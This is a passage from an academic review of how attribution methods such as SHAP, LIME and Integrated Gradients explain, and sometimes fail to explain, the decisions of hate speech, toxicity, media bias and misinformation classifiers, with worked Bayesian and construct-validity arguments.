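An additive explanation cannot represent the −3 term in the "not hate" classifier, which applies only when both words are present. A 20-token comment has about a million possible subsets of tokens, each with its own output, and an additive explanation summarises them in 21 numbers. Extended Shapley values can also score groups of tokens, but the same comment has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, far too many to show as a highlight.

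Token-level scores also leave out word order. "I do not hate them, I pity them" and "I hate them, I do not pity them" contain exactly the same words. A negative score on "not" shows that it made the comment look less hateful, but not which verb it negated. Methods that delete or mask words never rearrange them, so they do not measure the effect of word order.

Training a transformer classifier on a simple task cannot make it additive, except in trivial cases such as a constant output, so a simple task is no reason to take the scores at face value. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, using texts that repeat one word. In an additive model where "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 and b is 0, the texts "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect" must have logits of 1.5, 3 and 4.5. In a transformer, the attention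 weights of each token sum to 1, so the attention layer computes a weighted average of the vectors it attends to. When these vectors are identical, their average doesn't depend on how many there are. Every later step then receives the same input, and the logit stays constant. The argument works for any number of layers.

The proof omits positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in a real transformer. With them, the copies of "perfect" are no longer identical. BERT also puts a classification token at the start of the text, so each additional copy of "perfect" shifts the average slightly. In principle, a real network could therefore distinguish the texts and undo the averaging. Leemann and colleagues argue that doing so for every possible text would require an unreasonably large network.

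They also tested unmodified models. They generated texts from ten words with known weights and assigned labels so that the true relationship was exactly additive. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 all gave nearly constant outputs as the number of copies of "perfect" grew, while a plain network without attention learned the additive rule fairly well. Completeness requires the copies to share the constant output, so each copy's Shapley value shrinks as the text gets longer. For BERT and GPT-2, the SHAP scores were above the true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. Texts that repeat one word were rare in the training data, which may have made the failure look worse than it would be on ordinary texts.

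### Two numbers per token

Leemann and colleagues suggest describing each token by a value v, the logit it would produce alone, and an importance s, which determines how much it counts beside other tokens. Their model, called SLALOM, is a weighted average:

f = Σ α_i v_i, with α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

If "perfect" has a value of 3 and an exp(s) of 9, and "the" has a value of 1 and an exp(s) of 1, then the output for "the perfect" is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. An input that only repeats "perfect" still gives an output of 3, as in the proof's transformer.

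Leemann and colleagues compared SLALOM with additive scores by removing up to ten tokens from texts and using each explanation to predict how much the output would change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the best additive explanation, but SHAP did just as well in a test that used only how the tokens ranked in importance. Additive scores seem more misleading when someone reads them as amounts, for instance by adding up the scores of all identity words in a comment, than when someone uses them to find the most important words.

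SLALOM does not handle negation either. An average of 2 for "hate" and 0 for "not" always lies between 0 and 2, so it cannot reach the logit of −1 for "not hate". Leemann and colleagues note that their method does not cover the meaning of phrases and clauses.

### What direct queries restore

Despite these theorems, an auditor can still find out how a classifier responds to a particular change. To learn whether the classifier would still label "immigrants are rats" as hateful without "rats", the auditor can run it on both versions. This gives the exact answer for any model, however irregular. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model on the inputs it concerns.

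With continuous features, even many evaluations can miss a narrow spike between two tested points, so a guarantee requires a limit on how steeply the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, under one such limit, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a response to small changes in ten features with a probability above 90% and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

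Text needs no limit on steepness, because the number of possible edits is finite. But replacing one token of a 20-token comment with any other entry in BERT's vocabulary gives about 600,000 new texts, and replacing two gives about 170 billion. Most of these are nonsense that no user would write. An auditor has to decide which few edits matter, and the results hold for those texts and the version of the classifier tested.

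## What attribution has shown about classifiers of hate speech, toxicity, news bias and misinformation

Attribution has been most successful at exposing classifiers that react just because a text names a group. Researchers have also used it to explain errors in toxicity, news bias and misinformation classifiers, with more mixed results. Some checked their interpretation of the attribution scores by changing the texts or retraining the model, while others relied on the scores alone.

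### Identity terms

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They scored words with Sampling and Occlusion, which masks a word and measures how much the difference between the "hate" and "not hate" logits changes. The method repeats this with the neighbouring words replaced by others that a language model suggests, and averages the results so that a word's score depends less on its particular neighbours.

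Kennedy and colleagues averaged each word's scores over 1,586 test posts. The 20 highest-scoring words included slurs but also "jews", "muslim", "islam", "mosques" and "mexican". "Nitrous" was on the list too, probably because it begins with the same letters as a slur and may share a token with it.

To check whether identity terms caused false alarms, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained at least one of 25 such terms. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations. BERT flagged an average of 22% of the articles over ten training runs. When they deleted the 25 terms from all texts and retrained the model, it flagged only 10%. This is good evidence that the terms caused many of the false alarms, but the deletion also lowered the F1 score on the Gab test posts from 67.9 to 63.4.

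They had more success with a penalty on the attribution scores themselves. During training they added

α × Σ φ(w)²

to the loss, where φ(w) is the score of identity term w and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, the model again flagged 10% of the articles, but its F1 score was 66.7. Words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" moved up the list of influential words, which Kennedy and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned from the context of identity terms. However, "stayed" and "alive" moved up as well, and they have no obvious connection with hatred.

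Kennedy and colleagues picked the 25 terms from the highest-weighted words of a logistic regression on word counts, a much simpler model whose weights anyone can read directly. Attribution scores then showed that BERT had a similar problem, but attribution did not discover the terms on its own.

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, looked at individual sentences instead of averages. They fine-tuned BERT on 4,000 English and 5,000 Italian tweets and compared four attribution methods. The English model labelled "You are a smart woman" misogynous. The methods disagreed about why (the absolute scores for each method add up to 1):

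| Method | "smart" | "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| SHAP | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Deleting "woman" lowered the probability of "misogynous" by 0.48, while deleting "smart" raised it by 0.01. The model also labelled "Ann is in the kitchen" misogynous, with a probability of 0.53. Replacing "Ann" with "David" lowered the probability to 0.14.

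Attanasio and colleagues recommended SHAP and Sampling and Occlusion, and judged the gradient-based methods unreliable. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a handful of examples that they chose or wrote themselves. They also judged faithfulness by deleting one token at a time, which favours methods based on removing words. Even so, SHAP failed this test in one abusive tweet, where it gave a score of 0.24 to a vulgar word whose deletion changed the probability by only 0.0002. The gradient did narrowly rank "woman" first in the example above, and its norm was the best method in the planted-shortcut experiments on BERT.

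They supported one of their findings with a count of errors as well as examples. The scores had suggested a hypothesis about a vulgar word for the female genitals, so they looked at the test tweets that contained it. The model wrongly flagged 93% of the harmless ones, compared with 49% of harmless tweets in the whole test set.

### Commercial moderation services

The services that platforms buy have the same weakness. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five of them, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which runs the Perspective API. Only Amazon disclosed its model type, a multilingual BERT. The audit could still use SHAP, which requires only the services' outputs, but this took more than a million queries. For two of the services, it meant two weeks of continuous requests.

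Hartmann and colleagues explained only the services' errors, on HateXplain posts and on ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-generated statements about minorities. They grouped similar words and averaged their scores. In harmless texts that OpenAI's service had flagged, the words that contributed most included "gay", "muslim" and "chinese" on ToxiGen, and "jews" on HateXplain. Identity terms made up 26 of the 50 most influential word groups for Google's service. In hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" pushed the score towards "not hateful".

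Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and assigned each a likely cause. They agreed reasonably well on the sentences they both coded (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.6). They judged that an identity term in a neutral sentence caused between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of the false positives. But they put a neutral sentence in this category if the identity term was the only word highlighted by the SHAP scores, so the percentages don't independently confirm that the scores are right.

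Hartmann and colleagues found independent support in a separate experiment. When they swapped identity terms, most minority terms raised the hate score, especially terms for gay people. The swaps did not always fit the other evidence, however. Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but the word "Muslim" itself had little effect, and the researchers suspected that related words such as "Islam" caused the false flags.

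### When a high score on an identity term is informative

These studies found that particular models relied on identity terms, but they did not test how well a high attribution score on such a term predicts unfair treatment in an individual decision. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, applying 16 variants of attribution methods to BERT, RoBERTa and three prompted language models. They randomly sampled comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion but contained no slurs. For each prediction, they compared the strongest score on an identity term with the change in probability when they replaced the group with another.

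Occlusion and the L2 norm of the gradient were among the best methods, and occlusion did best on BERT. Methods that averaged the gradient's components did much worse, as in the experiments with planted shortcuts. The clearest figures come from 4,000 predictions that a prompted Qwen3-4B made on comments about black or white people. Replacing one group with the other changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the half of predictions with the highest gradient norms on identity terms, compared with 0.1 points in the other half.

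Some of this difference may reflect how confident the model was. When a probability is close to 0 or 1, its gradient is small for every word, and most edits change it little. Both the gradient and the effect of an edit tend to be larger near 0.5. A high gradient norm on "black" could therefore partly indicate a borderline decision. Wang and colleagues found that raw scores worked better than normalised ones, as we would expect if confidence contributed to the result.

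The scores were much less useful for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions trained or prompted to be less biased, and tried to pick the fairest using each model's average score on identity terms. No attribution method consistently did as well as directly measuring the effect of swapping those terms in a separate set of comments, which often took less computation. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against bias changes the attributions as well as the behaviour, so the same score can mean different things in two models.

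A model trained with a penalty like the one Kennedy and colleagues used might learn to produce low attribution scores without becoming fairer. Wang and colleagues trained BERT with several such penalties and repeated their test. Attention-based scores became much worse at identifying biased predictions, especially when the penalty had targeted attention. Occlusion and most methods based on the L2 norm still worked. An auditor who knows that a developer has penalised one kind of score should use another.

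### Trigger words in toxicity and news bias

Identity terms are easy to look for because an auditor can list them in advance, but other errors involve ordinary words whose effect depends on the sentence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The model classified 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but labelling every comment non-toxic would have achieved 92%. The model wrongly flagged 118 non-toxic comments and missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones.

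In false positives, Dhara and Sheth found that the attribution scores were concentrated on single words, such as a swear word or a political term. In false negatives, the scores were weak and spread over many words. They inferred that the model relied too heavily on isolated trigger words and failed to recognise indirect toxicity. They based this on examples they selected as representative, favouring confident predictions, and did not say how many they examined. They also did not delete or replace any of the trigger words to see whether the prediction changed.

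The weak token scores in false negatives are less informative than they seem. Because SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness, the scores must sum to nearly zero whenever the comment and the baseline both get a low toxicity score. This happens both when the model fails to detect a comment's toxicity and when the comment is harmless. The concentration of scores in false positives is better evidence, because completeness fixes only the total, not how it is divided among words.

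Such scores can be hard to interpret. The model correctly classified one harmless comment, giving it a 0.997 probability of being non-toxic. The words with the strongest Integrated Gradients scores were "away", "war" and "to", and it is unclear why any of these should make a comment harmless. As in the experiments with non-causal sentences, the prediction may have depended mainly on the absence of anything toxic.

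Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, sampled texts more systematically. He compared two detectors, bias-detector and a RoBERTa model with additional pretraining on related text, on BABE, a collection of news sentences that trained annotators labelled as biased or unbiased. For each model, he randomly drew up to 100 each of true positives, false positives and true negatives and applied SHAP to them. This gave 237 sentences for bias-detector, including 37 false positives, and 212 for the RoBERTa model, including 12 false positives. The RoBERTa model made fewer false positives but found only 70% of the biased sentences, compared with 80% for bias-detector.

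For bias-detector, the average size of the SHAP scores was larger in false positives than in true positives. Ghosh concluded that the model's internal evidence was stronger for its mistakes than for its correct detections. The RoBERTa model showed the opposite pattern, which he took as a sign that its scores matched its performance better.

However, Ghosh averaged absolute values, which count evidence against the "biased" label as well as evidence for it. In bias-detector's false positives, "illegal" had an average score of +0.14, but "said", "tuesday" and "could" had scores between −0.11 and −0.13. Large absolute scores could therefore mean that some words counted towards the label and others against it, rather than that the model had strong evidence of bias. Showing strong evidence of bias would require comparing the positive scores alone.

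The comparison of individual words is more convincing. "Illegal" supported the "biased" label in both true positives, where it scored 0.35, and false positives. In the RoBERTa model, forms of "claim" also appeared in both. A reporter may use "claims" to cast doubt on a statement or simply to attribute it, and these models seem to distinguish the two uses poorly. Ghosh did not test this by replacing "claims" with "says". He also left out false negatives, the biased sentences that the detectors missed.

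### Agreement with experts' highlights

BABE's annotators also marked the words that made a sentence biased, so researchers can compare a model's highlights with those of experts. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They used a balanced set of 2,762 sentences and kept 15% for testing.

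They measured agreement with the AUROC, which is the probability that a word marked by the experts has a higher score than an unmarked word. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect agreement 1. The experts had marked fewer than two tokens per biased sentence on average. The models classified well, with macro-F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.86, but their highlights agreed with the experts' much less:

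| Attribution method | AUROC across models and training methods |
|---|---|
| Attention from the classification token, last layer | 0.47–0.58 |
| Attention rollout | 0.43–0.52 |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 0.54–0.69 |

Chen and colleagues tested only attention-based scores, so the low agreement may be due more to attention than to the models. SHAP or the gradient norm might have agreed better with the experts. The experts are also an imperfect standard, because they agreed only moderately with one another on whether a sentence was biased (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

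They also trained the models to attend more to the words the experts had marked. For last-layer attention, this brought the highlights closer to the experts' only in RoBERTa, although it should have done so in every model. In BERT-large, the AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.49. For attention multiplied by its gradient, only RoBERTa-large improved.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models with plausible highlights also had faithful ones. They masked the words experts had marked, restored the original activity of up to 30 attention heads, and measured how much of the difference between biased and unbiased sentences returned. The models whose highlights agreed best with the experts were not consistently those in which a few heads restored most of the difference. The experiment intervenes on the model, but it tests whether a small part of the network carries the information, not whether the highlighted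 words determined the prediction. A model's highlights could be faithful even if it spreads its calculations over many heads.

### Keyword scores compared with retraining

Alsaid (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of AI Models in Misinformation Detection*, tried to establish how much classifiers depended on a known set of words, using 500,000 tweets with the hashtag #Ukraine. The classifiers sorted tweets into six kinds of "social noise", such as political affiliation and image curation, which may help misinformation spread. They did not judge whether the tweets were true, despite the paper's title. Each category had its own keywords, 102 in all.

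Alsaid applied LIME to 2,000 randomly sampled tweets per model. For correctly classified tweets, she took the 20 most influential words and calculated what share of their total absolute score fell on keywords. She then removed all keywords from the data, retrained each model and measured its accuracy again:

| Model | LIME score on keywords | Accuracy with keywords | Accuracy after retraining without them |
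|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 16.9% | 97.2% | 88.7% |
| BiLSTM with attention | 15.8% | 96.9% | 16.7% |
| Convolutional network | 22.4% | 96.7% | 87.1% |
| XGBoost | 10.4% | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Random forest | 16.1% | 91.7% | 83.8% |
| AdaBoost | 10.2% | 79.9% | 68.6% |

Alsaid concluded that most of the models relied mainly on context. The abstract gives the share of context as 89.6%, but that is the figure for XGBoost, and the average for the six models is about 85%. The BiLSTM's performance without keywords seems to contradict its LIME results completely. LIME gave it a slightly lower keyword share than RoBERTa, but when keywords were removed it did no better than guessing. Alsaid took this as evidence that the BiLSTM depended strongly on keywords.

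A failed training run is a more likely explanation for the retrained BiLSTM's accuracy of 16.67% and macro-F1 of 0.0476. A model gets exactly those scores when it puts every tweet in the same one of six equally common categories. Much simpler models reached 84% to 86% accuracy on the same texts, so the texts still contained enough information to classify most of them. The result therefore doesn't show that LIME underestimated the original BiLSTM's dependence on keywords.

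The other five results don't show that LIME was right either. Retraining produces a new model, which can learn to use words that the original ignored. If a classifier relied entirely on "government" and its replacement learned to use "minister" instead, accuracy would hardly fall. A more direct test would be to delete the keywords from test tweets and run the original model on them, although the resulting texts might be unlike those it was trained on.

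Within a single model, however, the two measures agree quite well. RoBERTa's keyword share was by far the highest for norms and beliefs (60%), and removing keywords lowered its F1 score most in that category, from 0.97 to 0.84. Political affiliation had no measurable keyword share and the smallest drop, from 0.97 to 0.91. The other four categories were in between on both measures. Wang and colleagues likewise found that scores were more useful for comparing predictions within one model than for comparing models.

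### Errors that highlights reveal and errors they miss

Attribution repeatedly suggested that some classifiers treated a word as sufficient evidence regardless of how the text used it. This affects people who name their own group and people who quote or describe hatred to oppose it. In the sample that Hartmann and colleagues read, counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives, and descriptive statements 9% to 35%. For OpenAI's service, another 10% were reclaimed slurs. Highlighting the slur is useful in such cases because it shows a reviewer which word to reconsider.

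In the same way, friendly words can cause a classifier to miss hostility. Hartmann and colleagues attributed 4% to 9% of the false negatives to positive terms. An attribution score can also identify these misleading words.

Token-level attribution can't identify an inference that the classifier failed to make. Implicit hate, which conveys contempt without slurs or threats, accounted for 19% to 28% of the false negatives. One example from ToxiGen links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Recognising this as racism requires connecting melanin with race, and a low score on "melanin" doesn't show whether the model did so. Hartmann and colleagues diagnosed such errors by reading the sentences, with the scores as an aid.

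Sarcasm poses a similar problem. One comment that Dhara and Sheth's model wrongly flagged as toxic begins with "Love it" and then mocks Hillary Clinton for looking down on the "deplorable masses". Token-level attribution can show which words raised the toxicity score, but not whether the model detected the sarcasm in "Love it".

Sometimes the text doesn't contain all the information needed to classify it. Kennedy and colleagues mention a post that reports criticism of Donald Trump for using a vulgar insult about Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that he was "simply speaking the truth". The hostility lies in the endorsement, which a reader can recognise only by relating the second sentence to the first and knowing what the insult implies. Other posts depend on who wrote them or what they were replying to, which is missing when the classifier receives only the text. Token-level attribution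 can't assign a score to this missing information because no token represents it.

People who read only the text face the same difficulty. Hartmann and colleagues were unsure about 9% to 18% of the errors they examined, in some cases because they needed more context to decide whether a text was hateful. In other cases they disagreed with the dataset's label. They judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful, and that 12% of the supposed false negatives from Amazon's and OpenAI's services were harmless.

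## Why a sensible highlight does not show that the concept was learned

Researchers also apply attribution to correct predictions, to check that a classifier is right for a good reason. But highlighted words that fit the label do not show that the model has learned the intended concept. A Bengali dataset of comments about men illustrates this, and its creators make the same point.

### A classifier for contempt of men

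Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Ben-Misandry*, set out to detect misandry, or hatred of men, which earlier Bengali datasets had not labelled. Genuine comments of this kind are rare online and hard to collect ethically, so they had the language model GPT-4.1 write all 5,000 comments. The comments average ten words and fall into six classes of almost equal size:

- Discredit: belittling men's competence or worth.
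- Stereotype and objectification: reducing men to providers, for example, or to aggressors.
- Mockery and emotional dismissal: ridiculing men's feelings or suffering.
- Threats and violence against men.
- Dominance and derailing: claiming female supremacy or derailing a discussion of men's issues.
- Non-misandric: neutral, factual or pro-equality comments.

The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to write each comment for a particular class and used that class as the label. Four Bengali speakers checked 500 of the comments, one reader per comment, and confirmed the large majority of the labels.

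The best classifier averages the probabilities of two fine-tuned transformers, BanglaBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. It labelled 96.6% of 500 held-out comments correctly. A linear model that adds up fixed weights for sequences of three to five characters labelled 91.8% correctly, only 24 fewer comments. These sequences don't cross word boundaries, so the linear model can't use word order. Vocabulary alone is evidently enough to classify most of this corpus correctly.

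To check that the transformers followed the class definitions and not some accidental correlation, Nipu and colleagues applied SHAP to individual predictions. In their example, the classifier assigned a comment to "dominance and derailing" with a probability of 0.989. The word for "custody" contributed most, followed by "men", and LIME picked out the same top words. "Custody" was also the most distinctive word of its class in the corpus, with a log-odds score of 10.63. (This score compares how common a word is in one class and in the other five.)

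SHAP, LIME and the word statistics all depend on the same synthetic corpus, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Suppose GPT-4.1 tends to mention custody when asked for a derailing comment. The word will then be distinctive of those comments in the corpus, the classifier will learn to rely on it, and both attribution methods will find it. Nipu and colleagues conclude that the agreement shows internal consistency with the generated data, not that the model understands misandry or would work on real comments. They interpret the 96.6% score similarly, mainly as evidence that the classifier can distinguish six of GPT-4.1's writing styles.

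### Two rules with the same highlight

The difficulty would remain if people had written the comments. Let c be 1 if a comment mentions custody and d be 1 if it contains the dismissive phrase "stop whining", and consider two invented classifiers:

word-list rule: f = c + d − 0.5

joint rule: f = 2cd − 0.5

The word-list rule counts each expression separately. The joint rule responds only when both are present, which is closer to the definition of derailing, since somebody has to dismiss a men's issue. Their results are:

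| | Word-list rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of "custody" in "stop whining about custody" | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of "stop whining" in the same comment | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of "derailing" for that comment | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Probability for "the court decides on custody next week" | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The two classifiers have the same output and the same SHAP highlight on the dismissive comment. They differ only on the neutral sentence about custody. Even the joint rule falls well short of the concept, because it would also flag a comment in which a father quotes the phrase to complain about it.

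Real highlights rarely match this exactly, so the argument is easier to apply with probabilities. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the classifier has learned contempt for men and that it merely detects keywords. A highlight led by "custody" has a probability of 0.90 if the model learned the concept, because the word identifies what the writer is dismissing. If the model detects keywords, the probability is 0.95. By Bayes' rule,

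P(concept | highlight) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

The sensible highlight has moved the auditor from 50% to 49%. Now suppose the auditor runs the neutral sentence and the classifier correctly calls it harmless. If this has a probability of 0.9 under the concept and 0.1 under the keyword rule, then

P(concept | correct verdict) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

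A result is strong evidence when it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. It is not enough for the result to be very likely if the model learned the concept. If a "custody" highlight were equally likely under both hypotheses, the auditor's probability that the model learned the concept would still be 50% after a thousand such highlights.

If the classifier labels the neutral sentence correctly, that is evidence mainly against rules that would probably mislabel it. A rule that requires a dismissive phrase as well as a listed word might label it correctly with a probability of 0.6. If that rule and the concept were equally likely beforehand, the correct label raises the probability that the classifier learned the concept from 50% to only 60%.

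Nipu and colleagues may already have some evidence of this kind. They mention that "custody" also occurs in neutral comments, and their classifier labelled 83 of the 84 neutral test comments correctly. If several of these contained the word, that would be evidence against the simplest keyword rule, but they don't report how many did. GPT-4.1 also wrote the neutral comments, so the classifier may recognise them by the words GPT-4.1 uses for pro-equality remarks, whether or not they mention custody.

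Training data can't determine which of two rules a model learns if the rules agree on nearly all of it. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) gives a mathematical version of this problem for text representations learned without labels. Under its assumptions, a text depends on a concept c and on other attributes z, such as topic and style, all independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Replacing c with a mixture such as 0.6c + 0.8z, and adjusting the other axis to match, gives a model that generates exactly the same texts with the same probabilities, so no amount of unlabelled text can show which axis is the concept.

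The labels used to fine-tune a classifier rule out many such mixtures, but they can't separate features that always occur together, as "Muslims" and "terrorists" did in the earlier example.

Classifiers do learn rules other than the intended concept that would still produce sensible highlights. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and other models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models had learned to answer yes when the sentences shared most of their words. On cases where this rule fails, they scored below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. Highlights on the shared words would probably have seemed sensible to most readers, since a sentence that follows from another often repeats its words.

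Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, found something similar in misinformation detection. They had a language model rewrite texts in a positive or negative tone, so that each tone went with one label in training and the other in testing. Averaged over 16 datasets, accuracy fell from 78% to 9% for a detector based on BERT and from 80% to 19% for one based on DeBERTa, a related model. A highlight on an angry word in a false article would look sensible, although anger doesn't make an article false. Wan and colleagues planted the link between tone and label and trained only a classifier on top of frozen encoders. Their results show how heavily a detector can rely on tone, but not how often existing detectors do so.

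### Expected and unexpected highlights

An odd highlight can be more informative than a sensible one. Suppose the word with the highest attribution in a comment flagged as misandric is "today", and the auditor initially thinks the classifier is equally likely to have learned the concept or some shortcut. If this highlight has a probability of 0.05 under the concept and 0.30 under the shortcut, the probability that the classifier learned the concept falls from 50% to 14%, which gives the auditor good reason to suspect a shortcut.

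An odd highlight is a good reason to suspect that a classifier has learned a shortcut, but a sensible highlight is not an equally good reason to rule one out. A classifier picks up words that accompany the concept in its training data, and most of these look relevant to a reader, so the shortcuts that are easiest to learn often look the least suspicious. For example, contemptuous comments about fathers mention custody, and racist comments mention the groups they attack.

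How strongly an odd highlight counts against a model depends on how often the attribution method produces one for a sound model. If "today" would rank first with a probability of 0.25 even in a model that had learned the concept, seeing it there only lowers the auditor's confidence that the concept was learned from 50% to 45%. Adebayo and colleagues found such false alarms in images, and newer experiments suggest that they can be very common there.

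In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. Only networks trained on the first version could use the watermark as a shortcut. They did use it, as their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

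Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, nevertheless highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks. The presence of a watermark in an image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance they assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

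Some of these highlights may still show influence accurately, because a network can react to a watermark it never saw in training. They would then be misleading only as evidence of a learned shortcut. The percentages don't carry over to text, because words have no edges or brightness. The nearest counterpart is the preference for certain positions and punctuation marks that researchers found in BERT. An auditor who sees a highlight on a full stop or the last word should consider that explanation before concluding that the classifier learned a shortcut.

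Developers can also make highlights look more sensible without changing the classifier's rule much. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner. Training objectives that penalised attribution outside the garment or rewarded attribution that matched its outline raised the share of importance on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned shortcuts by no more than 1.6 points. Adding pictures that showed only the garment raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, apparently because it removed the shortcut instead of correcting the explanation.

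If the same holds for text, a sensible highlight is even weaker evidence that a moderation system learned the concept when that system was trained to reproduce human highlights.

Readers also differ on which highlights are sensible. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked 744 people from six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, to label texts and mark the words that supported their choice. The groups differed systematically in the words they marked, and the highlights of 16 transformers generally agreed best with those of older and white annotators. The tasks were sentiment analysis and common-sense questions. The differences could well be larger for hate speech, because readers vary in how well they know slurs and coded expressions.

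### Construct validity

Social scientists have a name for the gap between a sensible measurement and a correct one. They call an unobservable concept such as intelligence or socioeconomic status a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the construct that its makers say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this idea to computational systems and divided it into seven aspects. Five of them translate readily into questions about a misandry classifier:

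| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the classifier cover what the definition includes, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures of misandry that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid measuring something else, such as talk about custody? |
| Predictive validity | Do its scores predict related facts that it did not use, such as complaints from readers? |

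A sensible highlight mainly supports face validity, meaning that the attribution looks plausible. Jacobs and Wallach call face validity a prerequisite, because measurements that look implausible are unlikely to be valid in other ways. But face validity is subjective and needs other evidence to support it. An odd highlight therefore counts against validity more strongly than a sensible one counts in its favor.

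Nipu and colleagues describe their ranking of distinctive words as a construct-validity check. The ranking shows that the generated comments use plausible vocabulary, which is again evidence of face validity. Comparing the ranking with the SHAP scores looks more like a test of convergent validity, but nobody had validated the ranking as a measure of misandry. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can give a "false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a score used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It treats arrests as a proxy for crimes, so it would probably agree with other scores that do the same, and the agreement would hide the flaw they share.

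The agreement between SHAP and LIME is closer to reliability, which means that repeating a measurement gives similar results. An instrument can be extremely reliable and still measure the wrong thing. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a language model score 348 submissions to a European consultation on AI for concern about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients above 0.99, but the scores' correlations with the same respondents' survey answers were only 0.03 to 0.18. The agreement between runs gave no sign of this gap. As they point out, some of it may reflect a real difference between what organisations emphasise in public and what they report in a survey.

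High accuracy doesn't show that the concept was learned either if the labels are in doubt. *How we do things with words* (2019), a guide to analysing text as social data, argues that accuracy indicates reliability more than validity when there is no objective standard for the label. Pita adds that people and models can make the same mistake. He cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had wrongly taken negative phrasing as a sign of rejection.

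Pita also has an objection that applies directly to lists of influential words. A classifier for care, one of the categories in a theory of moral judgement, may give high weights to "harm" and "suffering", which both fit the concept. But in this theory a text expresses care only if somebody suffers and the writer treats the suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance on it. A classifier could rely on the right words and never distinguish care from a complaint about unfairness. The highlight on "custody" has the same weakness, because contempt depends on how the writer relates custody to men, and a score for each word doesn't show whether the classifier used that relation.

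Pita wrote about prompted language models that code texts for researchers, but the objection also applies to fine-tuned classifiers. In that field too, researchers rarely check anything beyond agreement. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of papers that use language models as measuring instruments, found that researchers relied mostly on convergent validity and reported no validation for eight tasks in six papers.

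### When people dispute the definition

An auditor who asks whether a classifier learned the intended concept needs to know what that concept was. People disagree, for example, about whether misandry is hate speech. *Korean Online Hate Speech Dataset for Multilabel Classification* (2022) describes the two main positions. The first is that hostility to men is not equivalent to misogyny because men have more power. The second is that hate speech means stigmatising any group and expressing hostility to it, which includes hostility to men. The dataset uses the second. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) describes a compromise in which attacks on a dominant group count as hate speech only under stricter conditions, for example if they call for violence.

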